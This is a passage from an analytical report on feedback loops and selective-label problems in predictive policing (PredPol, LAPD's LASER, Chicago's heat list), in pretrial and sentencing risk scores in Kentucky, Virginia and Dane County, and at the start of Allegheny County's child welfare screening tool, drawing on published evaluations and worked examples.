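The map made almost no difference to how many people police arrested across whole divisions, or to their race, but arrests nearly doubled inside the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's choice of busier places, and arrests per reported crime were indeed flat in two divisions and lower in the third. Arrests per reported crime are a reasonable test of whether officers treated similar crimes alike. The raw count matters more for a feedback loop, because the training data for a model based on arrests would include nearly twice as many from the boxes. Even with the increase, only about 6 percent of the divisions' arrests took place there.

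The Black share of arrests inside the boxes was seven percentage points higher under the algorithm's map. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

The experiment could not measure some effects. Officers saw identical boxes on both kinds of day, so any extra suspicion they felt inside a marked box would cancel out of the comparison. The analysts also worked from police records, so bias in those records could have shaped both maps. The researchers counted arrests but not stops or searches, which are far more common. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were already biased, only that the choice of map did not detectably change them.

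The trial was also a poor test of feedback through the data. The algorithm was refitted every morning on the previous 365 days of crime reports. Even on the last day in Southwest Division, where the trial ran longest, police had used the algorithm's map on only about a third of those days. The analyst also had access to records from the days when police used that map, so any distortion could have spread to the control group.

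Runaway feedback requires patrols to keep returning to the same places, and in Southwest the algorithm sent them back much more often than the analyst did. The next day, 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place, compared with 27 percent of the analyst's. After a month, 62 percent of the algorithm's boxes were still there, compared with 3 percent of the analyst's.

### Does using reported crime break the loop?

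PredPol defended its system by saying that it used reported crimes, not arrests. For burglary and car theft, that is a good answer to the Oakland simulation, but not to the underreporting found in Bogotá. Brantingham and colleagues add that if reported crime did create a loop, it would lead police towards places where residents were already calling for help.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2021), a working paper about an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people, provides the best evidence on how patrols affect reported crime. In November 2019 the police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime map, which moved some of the boxes. The software kept computing the old boxes without showing them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with boxes that the same formula picked but officers were not sent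 to.

| Records per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of sending patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | 2.9 to 3.1 fewer |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.49 | 0.51 to 0.58 more |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | 0.8 more (weak evidence) |

Jabri estimates that patrols reduced serious crime by about 30 percent. In *To predict and serve?*, the full account of their Oakland simulation, Lum and Isaac (2016) assumed that a patrol would raise recorded drug crime by 20 percent. If Jabri's estimate is right, patrols had the opposite effect on the crimes that made up most of PredPol's data. A box that received more patrols would then produce fewer records and fall in the ranking, so the amplification factor could be below 1.

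Calls about shots fired rose, however, and this jurisdiction did use them in its forecast. Jabri suggests that officers in the boxes may have heard shots and called them in, or that residents were more willing to report shots with police nearby. In either case, knowing whether a forecast uses reports or arrests is not enough to tell whether a loop exists. That depends on whether an officer's presence adds more records of a given crime than it prevents. On these estimates, the fall in serious crime outweighs the rise in calls about shots, but a department that built its map mainly on shots fired or traffic offences could get runaway feedback even if it used no arrest data.

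The estimates are imprecise, and Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went. They are also less reassuring about racial disparities than the Los Angeles trial's results. When police patrolled a box, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people, with no detectable fall among Black people. There was weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. The two studies are compatible because Brantingham and colleagues compared one map with another, while Jabri compared directed patrols with none.

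Because their model does not account for police intervention, Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to later versions.

### How Operation LASER scored people

The LAPD launched Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in its Newton Division in 2011. Its designers compared it to a surgeon removing tumours. One part of the programme marked out zones with a lot of gun crime. The other, the Chronic Offender Program, ranked people using a formula that included their contacts with police.

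Analysts read arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, which officers fill in when they stop and question someone. They picked out people who seemed connected to violence or guns and gave each a score. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, an account by the programme's designers for the federal agency that funded it, lists the original rules:

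- 5 points for being a gang member
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on the person's record
- 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years

The four five-point items add up to 20 at most, but the designers report that the top ten people all had more than 25 points and the highest scorer had 31. Each of the top ten must therefore have had at least six police contacts in two years, and the highest scorer at least 11. People with the most serious records were ranked by their number of police contacts.

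After the ranking, an analyst wrote a bulletin on each person, with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent stops, that officers could read in their cars. In a hypothetical example, 24 points are enough to put someone on the list, and a man has 20 points from all four five-point items, plus three recent contacts.

| | Contacts in the past two years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 3 | 23 |
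| An officer stops him in February, and he joins the list | 4 | 24 |
| Officers who have seen the bulletin stop him four times by August | 8 | 28 |
| Two old contacts expire and officers stop him once more by December | 7 | 27 |

A second man with the same record, whom the police happened not to stop in February, keeps a score of 23 and stays off the list. By December their scores differ by four points, although neither has committed a new crime.

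The two-year limit keeps the score from growing forever. If officers stop the man at a steady rate, his contact points level off at twice the yearly number of stops. He can still stay on the list for as long as being listed leads to more stops. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork inside the department, described this cycle in a 2017 article. People with high scores were watched more closely, which made another stop more likely, and that stop raised their scores again.

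In 2017 the department changed the rules so that each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years added 5 points, as did each incident involving a gun. This tied the score more closely to recent violence, but it also gave one such arrest as much weight as five contacts. The written instructions did not explain what to do with arrests that prosecutors rejected.

### What the inspector general found in the files

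The most detailed evidence on how the programme worked in practice comes from the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. The office's staff reviewed a database of 637 people the department had designated as chronic offenders and visited eight of the city's 21 police areas.

Some of their findings support Brayne's account. According to a department document, officers who saw listed people "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go". Each field interview produces a card, and analysts searched these cards for contacts. In one area's bulletins, officers were instructed to stop the person, and in later versions to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". The department's standard bulletin, by contrast, included a warning that it gave no grounds for detaining anyone.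 Several people in the database had between 20 and 45 recorded contacts.

Other findings suggest that the loop was often weak. Nobody had defined a "quality" contact in writing, but staff told the inspector general's office that it meant a stop whose card mentioned a gun in the underlying incident. If analysts applied that rule strictly, few of the routine stops in the example above would have earned a point. Among people whose scores the database broke down by category, most had fewer than five contacts and nearly 10 percent had none.

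Officers also failed to find people on the list in about 70 percent of their recorded attempts to visit them or check on their parole or probation. Nearly 30 percent of people in the database had no recorded follow-up. Arrests and stops made up almost half of the 2,250 updates, but the inspector general usually could not tell whether the programme had prompted them or an analyst had just copied them into the file. An evaluator would need to know how many the programme prompted to calculate an amplification factor. The designers reported that police had arrested 87 of the first 124 listed people by August 2012, but without a comparison group, that figure does not show how many of the arrests the programme prompted.

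Who was listed often did not depend on points. Five of the eight areas took suggestions from officers and detectives, and two did not use points. The database contained 112 people with a score of zero, and 44 percent of those with detailed scores had at most one arrest for violence. Listing people without the formula avoids its feedback loop, but officers' suggestions depend on whom they already know. This can produce a similar loop, with no record of how it works.

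People on the active list were 53 percent Hispanic and 31 percent Black, similar to the people the department had arrested for serious violence since 2012, who were 49 percent Hispanic and 34 percent Black. This comparison cannot establish whether those arrests were a fair measure of violence.

### Chicago's list and its arrests

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, unannounced to warn him against committing further crimes. Lum and Isaac report that he had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was on the Strategic Subject List, often called the heat list, which named the people a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The 2013 version had 426 names and relied mainly on arrest networks. It gave high scores to people police had arrested with someone who was later murdered, or with an associate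 of that person.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, evaluated this pilot in 2016 by comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Listed people were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One explanation the researchers offered for the arrests was that some officers used the list to find leads in unsolved shootings. They also found no effect on the city's homicide trend.

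Even if those extra arrests were all justified, they could bias the data. Suppose a listed group and an unlisted group are the same size, and 20 people in each commit a shooting. Police normally solve one shooting in five, but two in five when the suspect is on the list, so they arrest eight listed people and four unlisted ones. An analyst who uses arrests as the label will conclude that the listed people were twice as dangerous and that the list was accurate. A model retrained on those arrests would give high scores to people with similar records.

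Shooting victims provide a partial check, because a person with a gunshot wound usually reaches a hospital and enters the records whether or not police are watching. The researchers found no difference between the matched groups in how often people were shot, but they did find a difference in arrests, which depend more on police attention. Label contamination would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove it, since shootings are rare and the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

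Later versions of the list scored about 400,000 people and drew on arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, so if a score drew police attention that led to an arrest, that arrest could affect later scores. It is not known how much this happened. In January 2020, a review by Chicago's inspector general found unreliable scores, poor training for officers and weak control over who could see the results. The inspector general also warned that the models may have attached consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction.

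### What officers and commanders did with the predictions

Officers in both cities could largely decide whether to follow the forecast, whereas simulations assume that they do. RAND's researchers found that Chicago's commanders received names with little guidance on how to use them, and that headquarters rarely followed up. In Los Angeles, four of the eight areas that the inspector general's office visited sent letters to people on the list. One area told patrol officers to try to contact listed people daily, while two did nothing after listing them. Newton Division, where the programme began, handed over only four bulletins and said it had never distributed them to officers. Three areas that had not yet joined the programme also wrote bulletins.

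Some of these departures from the rules were deliberate. Area staff often gave the inspector general good reasons for them, and some had apparently stopped circulating bulletins because residents objected. Because the programme differed from station to station, no single measure of feedback could describe it.

Officers also followed the maps loosely. In the PredPol trial, patrols spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box. In 2018, LAPD vehicle trackers recorded 138,498 hours in the LASER zones. Just over half came from empty parked cars, and in three areas the zone included a police building where officers left their vehicles. Stops and other activity that officers started themselves took up about half an hour per zone per day. The inspector general found little such activity in PredPol's boxes either. These patrols had so few chances to discover crime that they could have added only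 a few records, which is another reason to doubt that the maps produced runaway feedback in Los Angeles.

Brayne also found resistance to tracking officers, who did not necessarily want data collected about their own movements even if they welcomed data about suspects. During her fieldwork, patrol cars carried location devices that the department had not switched on because the police union objected.

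Nobody tested whether police lost skill. The trial's analysts spent up to two hours a day studying crime reports before placing their boxes, work that the software did automatically. An analyst who stopped doing this work might become less familiar with local crime patterns, but the researchers never asked analysts to make maps unaided after a period of relying on the algorithm. The closest evidence on judgment is that commanders and officers often did not follow the maps or lists, which suggests neglect more than automation bias.

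### How the programmes ended

The LAPD suspended its chronic offender database in August 2018, after a public meeting about data-driven policing, and ended Operation LASER in April 2019, a month after the inspector general's review. It dropped PredPol a year later, citing the cost during the pandemic. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reported that the department had used the software for years without establishing how it affected crime. Chicago retired its list in November 2019, and neither city ended its programmes because someone had measured a feedback loop.

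PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Its engineers went to SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab and turned it into a patrol-planning product.

Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) report in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that British police forces are under political pressure to adopt AI on a large scale. They describe uses such as crime maps, predictions of reoffending and facial recognition. They asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to judge 13 uses of AI in groups. All three groups that rated crime maps accepted them on condition that there were rigorous checks. All four that rated risk profiles of individuals rejected them outright, objecting more to the premise than to any technical fault. Most participants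 came through a police programme on racial disparities, so their views may not match those of police or the public at large.

Jorgensen and colleagues also point out that combining police records with hospital and ambulance data can make maps of violence less dependent on patrols. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether British forces do this, or whether they retrain their models on records that earlier forecasts influenced. Police forces can choose whether to use the national register of public-sector algorithms, and by 2025 it had only two entries from them.

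## Risk scores before judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Bail decisions create selective labels because a court sees outcomes only for the people it releases, whereas a police patrol can add records to the data. A score that leads judges to release more or fewer people therefore changes whose outcomes appear in the data for the next score. The size of that change depends on how closely judges follow the score. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia partly followed it, and apparently did so less over time.

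### What a court learns from the people it releases

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in a court's records. Sixty have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back, and 10 percent of this group would miss a hearing if released. The other 40 have nobody with them, and 40 percent of this group would miss a hearing if released. The judge can see the relatives, but nobody records their presence in the database.

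| What the judge does | Released with a relative | Released without one | Missed hearings | Rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds nearly everyone who has no relative there | 60 | 10 | 10 | 14% |
| Becomes more lenient after a low score | 60 | 30 | 18 | 20% |
| Becomes stricter after a high score | 40 | 0 | 4 | 10% |
| Releases everyone | 60 | 40 | 22 | 22% |

The defendants are the same in every row, but a model trained on the strict period will put their risk at 10 percent, and one trained on the lenient period will put it at 20 percent. With a judge like this, an error tends to reverse direction instead of growing. If the model overestimates the group's risk, the judge releases only the safest defendants, they do well, and the next model underestimates the group's risk. In the urn model, errors grew because each find made the next patrol there more likely.

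The example assumes the judge reads the relatives correctly. If releases were unrelated to risk, the recorded rate would be about 22 percent regardless of how many people were released, and retraining would do no harm. If the judge released nobody from the group, the next model would have to estimate the group's risk from defendants with different records.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

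Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes when a court assigns cases to judges in rotation. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, and a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have held.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used differences in leniency between judges to test a model. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. An analyst uses a model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If five of those ten missed court, jailing all ten would have left 80 people released and ten failures, two fewer than under the strict judge. The court knows the outcome for everyone in this comparison because they were all released. The method can only test rules stricter than the lenient judge's,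 because no one knows what the ten people that judge jailed would have done.

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull use extrapolation to estimate what the failure rate would be if every defendant were released. For example, if judges who release 60, 75 and 90 percent of defendants have failure rates of 10, 13 and 16 percent among those released, a straight line through the three points reaches 18 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. The researchers draw the line separately for Black and white defendants to estimate each group's average risk, which they use as a benchmark for testing judges and algorithms for discrimination.

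Both methods fail if cases are not assigned close to randomly, for example if one judge gets the serious charges. The first also requires lenient judges to be about as good as strict ones at assessing risk from information missing from the database. If the lenient judge is better at this, the 90 are an unusually safe group and the model looks better than it is. The second depends on the shape of the line, especially when few judges release nearly everyone. Judges also set conditions such as drug tests, which can change how a defendant behaves, so the outcome may depend on which judge releases the defendant.

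A widely followed score would weaken both methods, because they rely on disagreement between judges. If every judge followed the score exactly, there would be no lenient judges whose decisions could be used to fill in the missing outcomes.

### When bias in the decision lowers the score

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that selective labels can cause a model trained on biased decisions to reverse the bias, although critics of risk scores often argue that such a model must repeat it. In their main example, a police officer searches a white pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband is at least c, and a Black pedestrian if it is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officer's bias. The officer judges that chance partly from behaviour that isn't recorded in the data.

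Suppose 100 white pedestrians and 100 Black pedestrians behave in the same ways. In each group, 20 look very suspicious, and half of those carry contraband. Another 30 look slightly suspicious, and 20 percent of them carry it. The other 50 look ordinary, and 4 percent of them carry it. So 18 percent of each group carries contraband. Officers search only the 20 very suspicious white pedestrians, but they search all 50 Black pedestrians who look very or slightly suspicious. The patterns a model learns from this data depend on the outcome the analyst trains it to predict.

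| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 50% | 32% |
| Whether an officer searched the person | 20% | 50% |
| Contraband found, counting everyone not searched as carrying none | 10% | 16% |

In the first row, police searched Black pedestrians on weaker evidence, so more of those searched were innocent and the model rates the group as less risky. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that as τ rises, the predicted risk for the group facing discrimination falls or stays the same, while the prediction for the other group does not change. The model still overstates the risk of both groups, since both figures are far above 18 percent, but it overstates the risk of white pedestrians more.

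The other two rows show ordinary inherited bias. If an agency gives one group extra attention, training a model to imitate its staff or filling in missing outcomes as zeros raises that group's scores.

Reversal also fails when the label is biased, which is the most serious limitation for criminal justice. Rambachan and Roth assume that search records correctly show who carried contraband. If officers let off half of the white people on whom they found contraband, the recorded rate for white pedestrians would fall from 50 to 25 percent, below the 32 percent for Black pedestrians, and the reversal would disappear. Other conditions matter less or are harder to check. The result holds despite random errors by officers if the errors meet a technical condition. If the law forbids race as an input, the result holds when other inputs reveal race almost perfectly; otherwise, the gap can move either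 way. Discrimination that comes from stereotypes rather than a lower threshold may have a different effect.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with New York City's stop-and-frisk records of more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some of the real searches to imitate officers with different levels of bias, so that Black people made up 80 to 95 percent of the remaining searches. They let the simulated officers use the recorded reason for the stop but hid it from the model. As bias rose, fewer Black people were in the top half of predicted risk when the model predicted contraband among those searched, and more were when it predicted either of the alternatives. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works with realistic data. It cannot show how biased the real officers were, because it uses only searches that those officers chose to make.

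Bail decisions have the same structure, but with the sign reversed. A judge who is biased against Black defendants releases only those who seem especially safe, so those released should do well, and a model trained on them should give Black defendants lower risk scores. Whether that happens depends on the outcome the model is trained to predict. The court itself observes missed hearings, but if the outcome is rearrest, heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could cancel or outweigh the effect.

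Rambachan and Roth study a single round of training. If officers acted on the first row of the table and searched fewer Black pedestrians, they would presumably search only those who seemed most suspicious, and the next model's estimate for the group would rise again. As in the courtroom example, the estimate would alternately rise and fall unless the label was biased, in which case the same error could enter in every round.

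### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider the score. It also recommended that they not demand money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk, though they could still do so.

According to The Intercept's (2020) account of a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months afterward, with larger increases for low and moderate risk defendants. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet.

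The effect on releases was even smaller. In a policy brief on the two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate rose by about 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Changing bail terms does not always change who is released, because some of the people who no longer had to pay would have paid anyway.

The 4 points matter more to the feedback loop than the 13. Suppose the 63 people whom judges would have released anyway miss court 10 percent of the time, and the four extra people miss it twice as often. The recorded rate then rises from 10 to 10.6 percent. Full compliance could have changed the data far more, because it would have added 37 people whom the courts had rarely observed before. Kentucky's judges kept the loop weak by mostly ignoring the recommendation. As they gradually returned to their old habits,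 the sample of released defendants presumably became more like it was before.

### A recommendation as cover for judges

The 2011 law also allowed a test of why judges respond to a score. Most judges already had the score before June 2011, and the law added a recommendation only in some cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared defendants with fewer than 14 points, who got the lenient recommendation, with defendants at 14 or above, who did not. If judges used the score only as information, adding a recommendation based on the same score should not have changed their decisions.

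After the law required judges to look at the score, decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for low and moderate risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had never looked at the score before. Albright estimated that judges had already been consulting it in about 80 percent of cases, and used that figure to separate the effect of seeing the score from the effect of the recommendation. In the revised version, Albright (2025) concludes that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

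The clearest evidence comes from people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A "low risk" label gives a judge no new information about them. Before the law, judges gave 66 percent of them bail without money, and afterwards the share rose by 14 or 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging for a judge. If a defendant commits a crime after release, an elected judge can point to the legislature's rule.

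This differs from automation bias, because a judge who wants protection from blame may not have changed their opinion of the defendant. Better training in statistics would not change such a judge's behaviour, but changing who takes the blame might. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, in which releases fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of the recommendations as they can in Kentucky.

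According to the 2024 version, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with the same score had received similar treatment. Afterward, Black defendants overall were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

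Most of the difference arose between judges rather than within any one judge's courtroom. When Albright's analysis allowed for judges responding differently to the law, the racial gap in the effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants responded less, by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in the Black share of their cases, but this relationship was not statistically significant after accounting for whether a county was rural. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation may offer less political protection in more racially mixed counties, which is plausible but unproven.

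Because of this pattern, an analyst who retrained a statewide model on later records would have more data on outcomes under lenient bail from mostly white counties. If those counties also have different police or better transport to court, the model could treat differences between counties as differences between people. The studies of the 2011 law show how judges' decisions changed, but they do not establish whether anyone retrained Kentucky's score on such records.

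### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia used risk scores at sentencing. A 1994 reform had lengthened prison terms for violent offenders, and the legislature wanted to free up space by diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. The state's sentencing commission built a score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences and introduced it statewide in July 2002. If a defendant's score fell below a cutoff, staff ticked a box on the front of the sentencing worksheet to recommend an alternative punishment.

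The commission had built the score from 1,500 past offenders who had either avoided prison and jail or recently left them. The score predicted whether a person would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. Counting from release reduces the problem of selective labels, because nearly everyone imprisoned on such charges is eventually released and their outcome can be recorded, though late. Counting from sentencing would make an agency's records misleading, because someone who spent two of the three years in prison would have only one year to reoffend outside. If a high score had led to the long sentence, the score would have made that person look safer in the next data set.

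Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff, who should be alike except for the ticked box. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges were therefore paying attention, but they granted the recommended diversion in only 44 percent of cases. Most sentences followed guilty pleas, so prosecutors also had a large part in these decisions.

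They then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after July 2002. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change. Sentences fell by roughly 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The state had designed the tool only to shorten sentences, but judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to sentence more harshly.

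Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that new felony convictions fell, although moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced crime. New felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues had estimated that following an algorithm in bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that estimates like this count some of judges' deliberate choices as errors.

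Age is the main example. Being under 30 added 13 points to the Virginia score, while five or more previous spells in prison or jail added only nine. Judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame, and many continued to be lenient despite the high scores. The score still raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by 12 percent. If judges had complied fully, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent. Whether these overrides were mistakes depends on the purpose of a sentence. They had a downside if the only aim is to prevent crime, but under the law, punishment also depends on blame.

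The results on race are less clear. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk rating than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence under the ordinary guidelines. The score's use of employment and marital status contributed to this gap. But racial disparities in sentences did not measurably change statewide, although the data cannot rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in Black defendants' sentence lengths relative to white defendants'. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with the same score.

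A separate score for sex offenders, introduced in 2001, could only lengthen the recommended sentence. Sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac think the absence of a high-risk mark protected judges from blame for being lenient, and several judges told them so in interviews. Albright later proposed the same mechanism for Kentucky.

Judges appeared to use the nonviolent score less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find it useful. Court staff also failed to complete it for about 30 percent of apparently eligible defendants, partly because plea deals had already fixed the sentence. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), finds no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Its simulations suggest that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for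 young defendants.

Judges in both states used the scores less over time, which is evidence against the fear that judges depend more on a score the longer they have it. The decline does not show whether they lost skill. A judge who ignores a score may be exercising sound judgment or returning to habit, and neither state tested judges without the score after years of having it.

### The trial in Dane County

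Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, whereas Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score with fixed weights. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the supporting criminal history only when the last digit was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the defence described the person's job and family. Assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

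Random assignment helps with selective labels in a way that a before-and-after study cannot. In Dane County, judges mainly choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges grant 700 signature bonds, and 100 of those defendants commit a new offence. With the score, they grant 730, and again 100 offend. Randomisation makes the number of defendants who would offend on a signature bond about the same in both halves. Because 100 of them received signature bonds in each half, judges must have set cash bail for about the same number of them in each half too. The 30 extra signature bonds therefore went to people who would not have offended. This calculation gives the difference in errors between the two halves, but not the total in either, and doesn't require knowing what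 any defendant on cash bail would have done.

In the real trial, the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions. Always following them would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

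The trial may understate the score's influence. The same judges saw the printout in some cases and not in others, so they could have learned which facts it counted and applied them in every case. Decisions with and without the printout would then look alike even if the score had changed how the judges thought. For the same reason, the trial could not detect whether judges lost skill by relying on the score.

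The Dane County results also depend on which judges heard the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the county's data to simulate judges who either kept the original decision or switched to the recommendation. The estimated effect of the score changed with how responsive the simulated judges were to the recommendation. A null result in one county is therefore weak evidence about a county where judges have different habits, or about the same county after an election brings in new judges.

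### Which judges gain by overriding

Overrides are common wherever anyone has counted them. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. The effect of overrides on accuracy depends on whether the judge has information that isn't included in the score.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm, holding the release rate equal. They did this because a judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or commit crimes. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the benchmark was the 80 whom the algorithm would have released. They used differences between judges to estimate how defendants held by a particular judge would have behaved if released.

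Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. Allowing only the better judges to override could in principle work better than banning overrides or allowing them for everyone, but an agency would need enough cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

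The Dane County result, where the judge outperformed the recommendation, seems to conflict with this one because the two comparisons measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested how well the judges and the score each ranked defendants. The Dane County analysis tested the recommendation as issued, including its rule for how much risk justifies cash bail. A score can rank people well and still come with a rule that is too strict or too lenient.

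Random overrides can help an analyst check a risk score, a benefit that measures of a judge's accuracy don't capture. If a judge releases high-scoring defendants for reasons unrelated to their risk, those defendants are close to a random sample of the people whom the score would have kept in jail, and their outcomes can show whether the score was too high. A skilled judge releases the safest high scorers, which is better for the defendants and the public but makes the whole group look safer than it is. If most judges elsewhere are like most judges in this city, a real court should expect smaller swings than those in the courtroom example, where the judge read the relatives correctly.

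### Old records after bail reform

Risk scores are often introduced as part of a wider reform, in which case they are based on records from the system that the reform replaced. *Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) opens with an imaginary county that made a popular score the centrepiece of its bail reform. Two years later, the county still jails many poor people whom it could safely release.

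Old training data can contribute to such a failure. In the example at the start, a cautious judge released 70 of 100 defendants, and ten of them missed court, a rate of 14 percent. If the county then began sending text messages before each hearing, and these prevented 30 percent of missed hearings, the same 70 people would miss seven hearings, or 10 percent. A model trained on the old records would still predict 14 percent, overstating the risk of the people it had the most data on.

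Reform also changes whom judges release. If they now release 90 of the 100, including 30 without a relative in court, the reminders cut missed hearings from 18 to about 12.6, again 14 percent of those released. The old prediction is right on average only because two errors cancel. In a county that adopted the reminders without releasing more people, it would overestimate missed hearings by the full amount.

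The overestimate lasts if the county jails everyone with a predicted risk above 12 percent, because nobody in this group then goes home or gets a reminder, and the county never collects data showing that their risk has fallen. If judges override the score often enough, or the county releases some people regardless of it, an analyst can use the new outcomes to correct the model.

In a separate study, Albright (2025) found that under Kentucky's later Administrative Release programme, release without money bail or an unsecured bond rose by 50 percentage points among eligible low-level arrestees, more than three times the earlier rate. A model fitted to records from before the programme would have little data on many of the people now released. The Public Safety Assessment is slow to reflect such changes because its weights are fixed and come from about 750,000 past cases.

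## Allegheny County's child welfare score and the data it produces

Allegheny County has published more about its training data than the police departments and courts described so far, so outsiders can partly check whether a feedback loop formed there. Scores did not affect the outcome labels used to train the first two versions of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, because those outcomes were complete before anyone used a score. Scores may have affected the labels used to refit the model in July 2019. From the first day the tool was used, a decision made with one score could also affect the inputs to a family's next score.

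### What goes into the score

Pennsylvania law divides reports of maltreatment into abuse and neglect referrals. The county must investigate every abuse referral, whatever its score. Staff have discretion only over neglect referrals, which make up about four fifths of the total. Before August 2016, they decided whether to investigate these without any risk assessment tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, though they could search the same records that the model now uses.

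Those earlier decisions look inconsistent when compared with the model's scores. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), screeners had investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk cases. Only 1 percent of the lowest-risk cases they investigated led to a removal within two years.

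Version 1 used records from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, along with neighbourhood poverty rates. Its developers tested more than 800 variables and kept 112. Version 2 dropped public benefits and most of the detailed treatment records because those data had changed since the training period. It added birth records and the allegations in the current referral. Neither version used race as an input.

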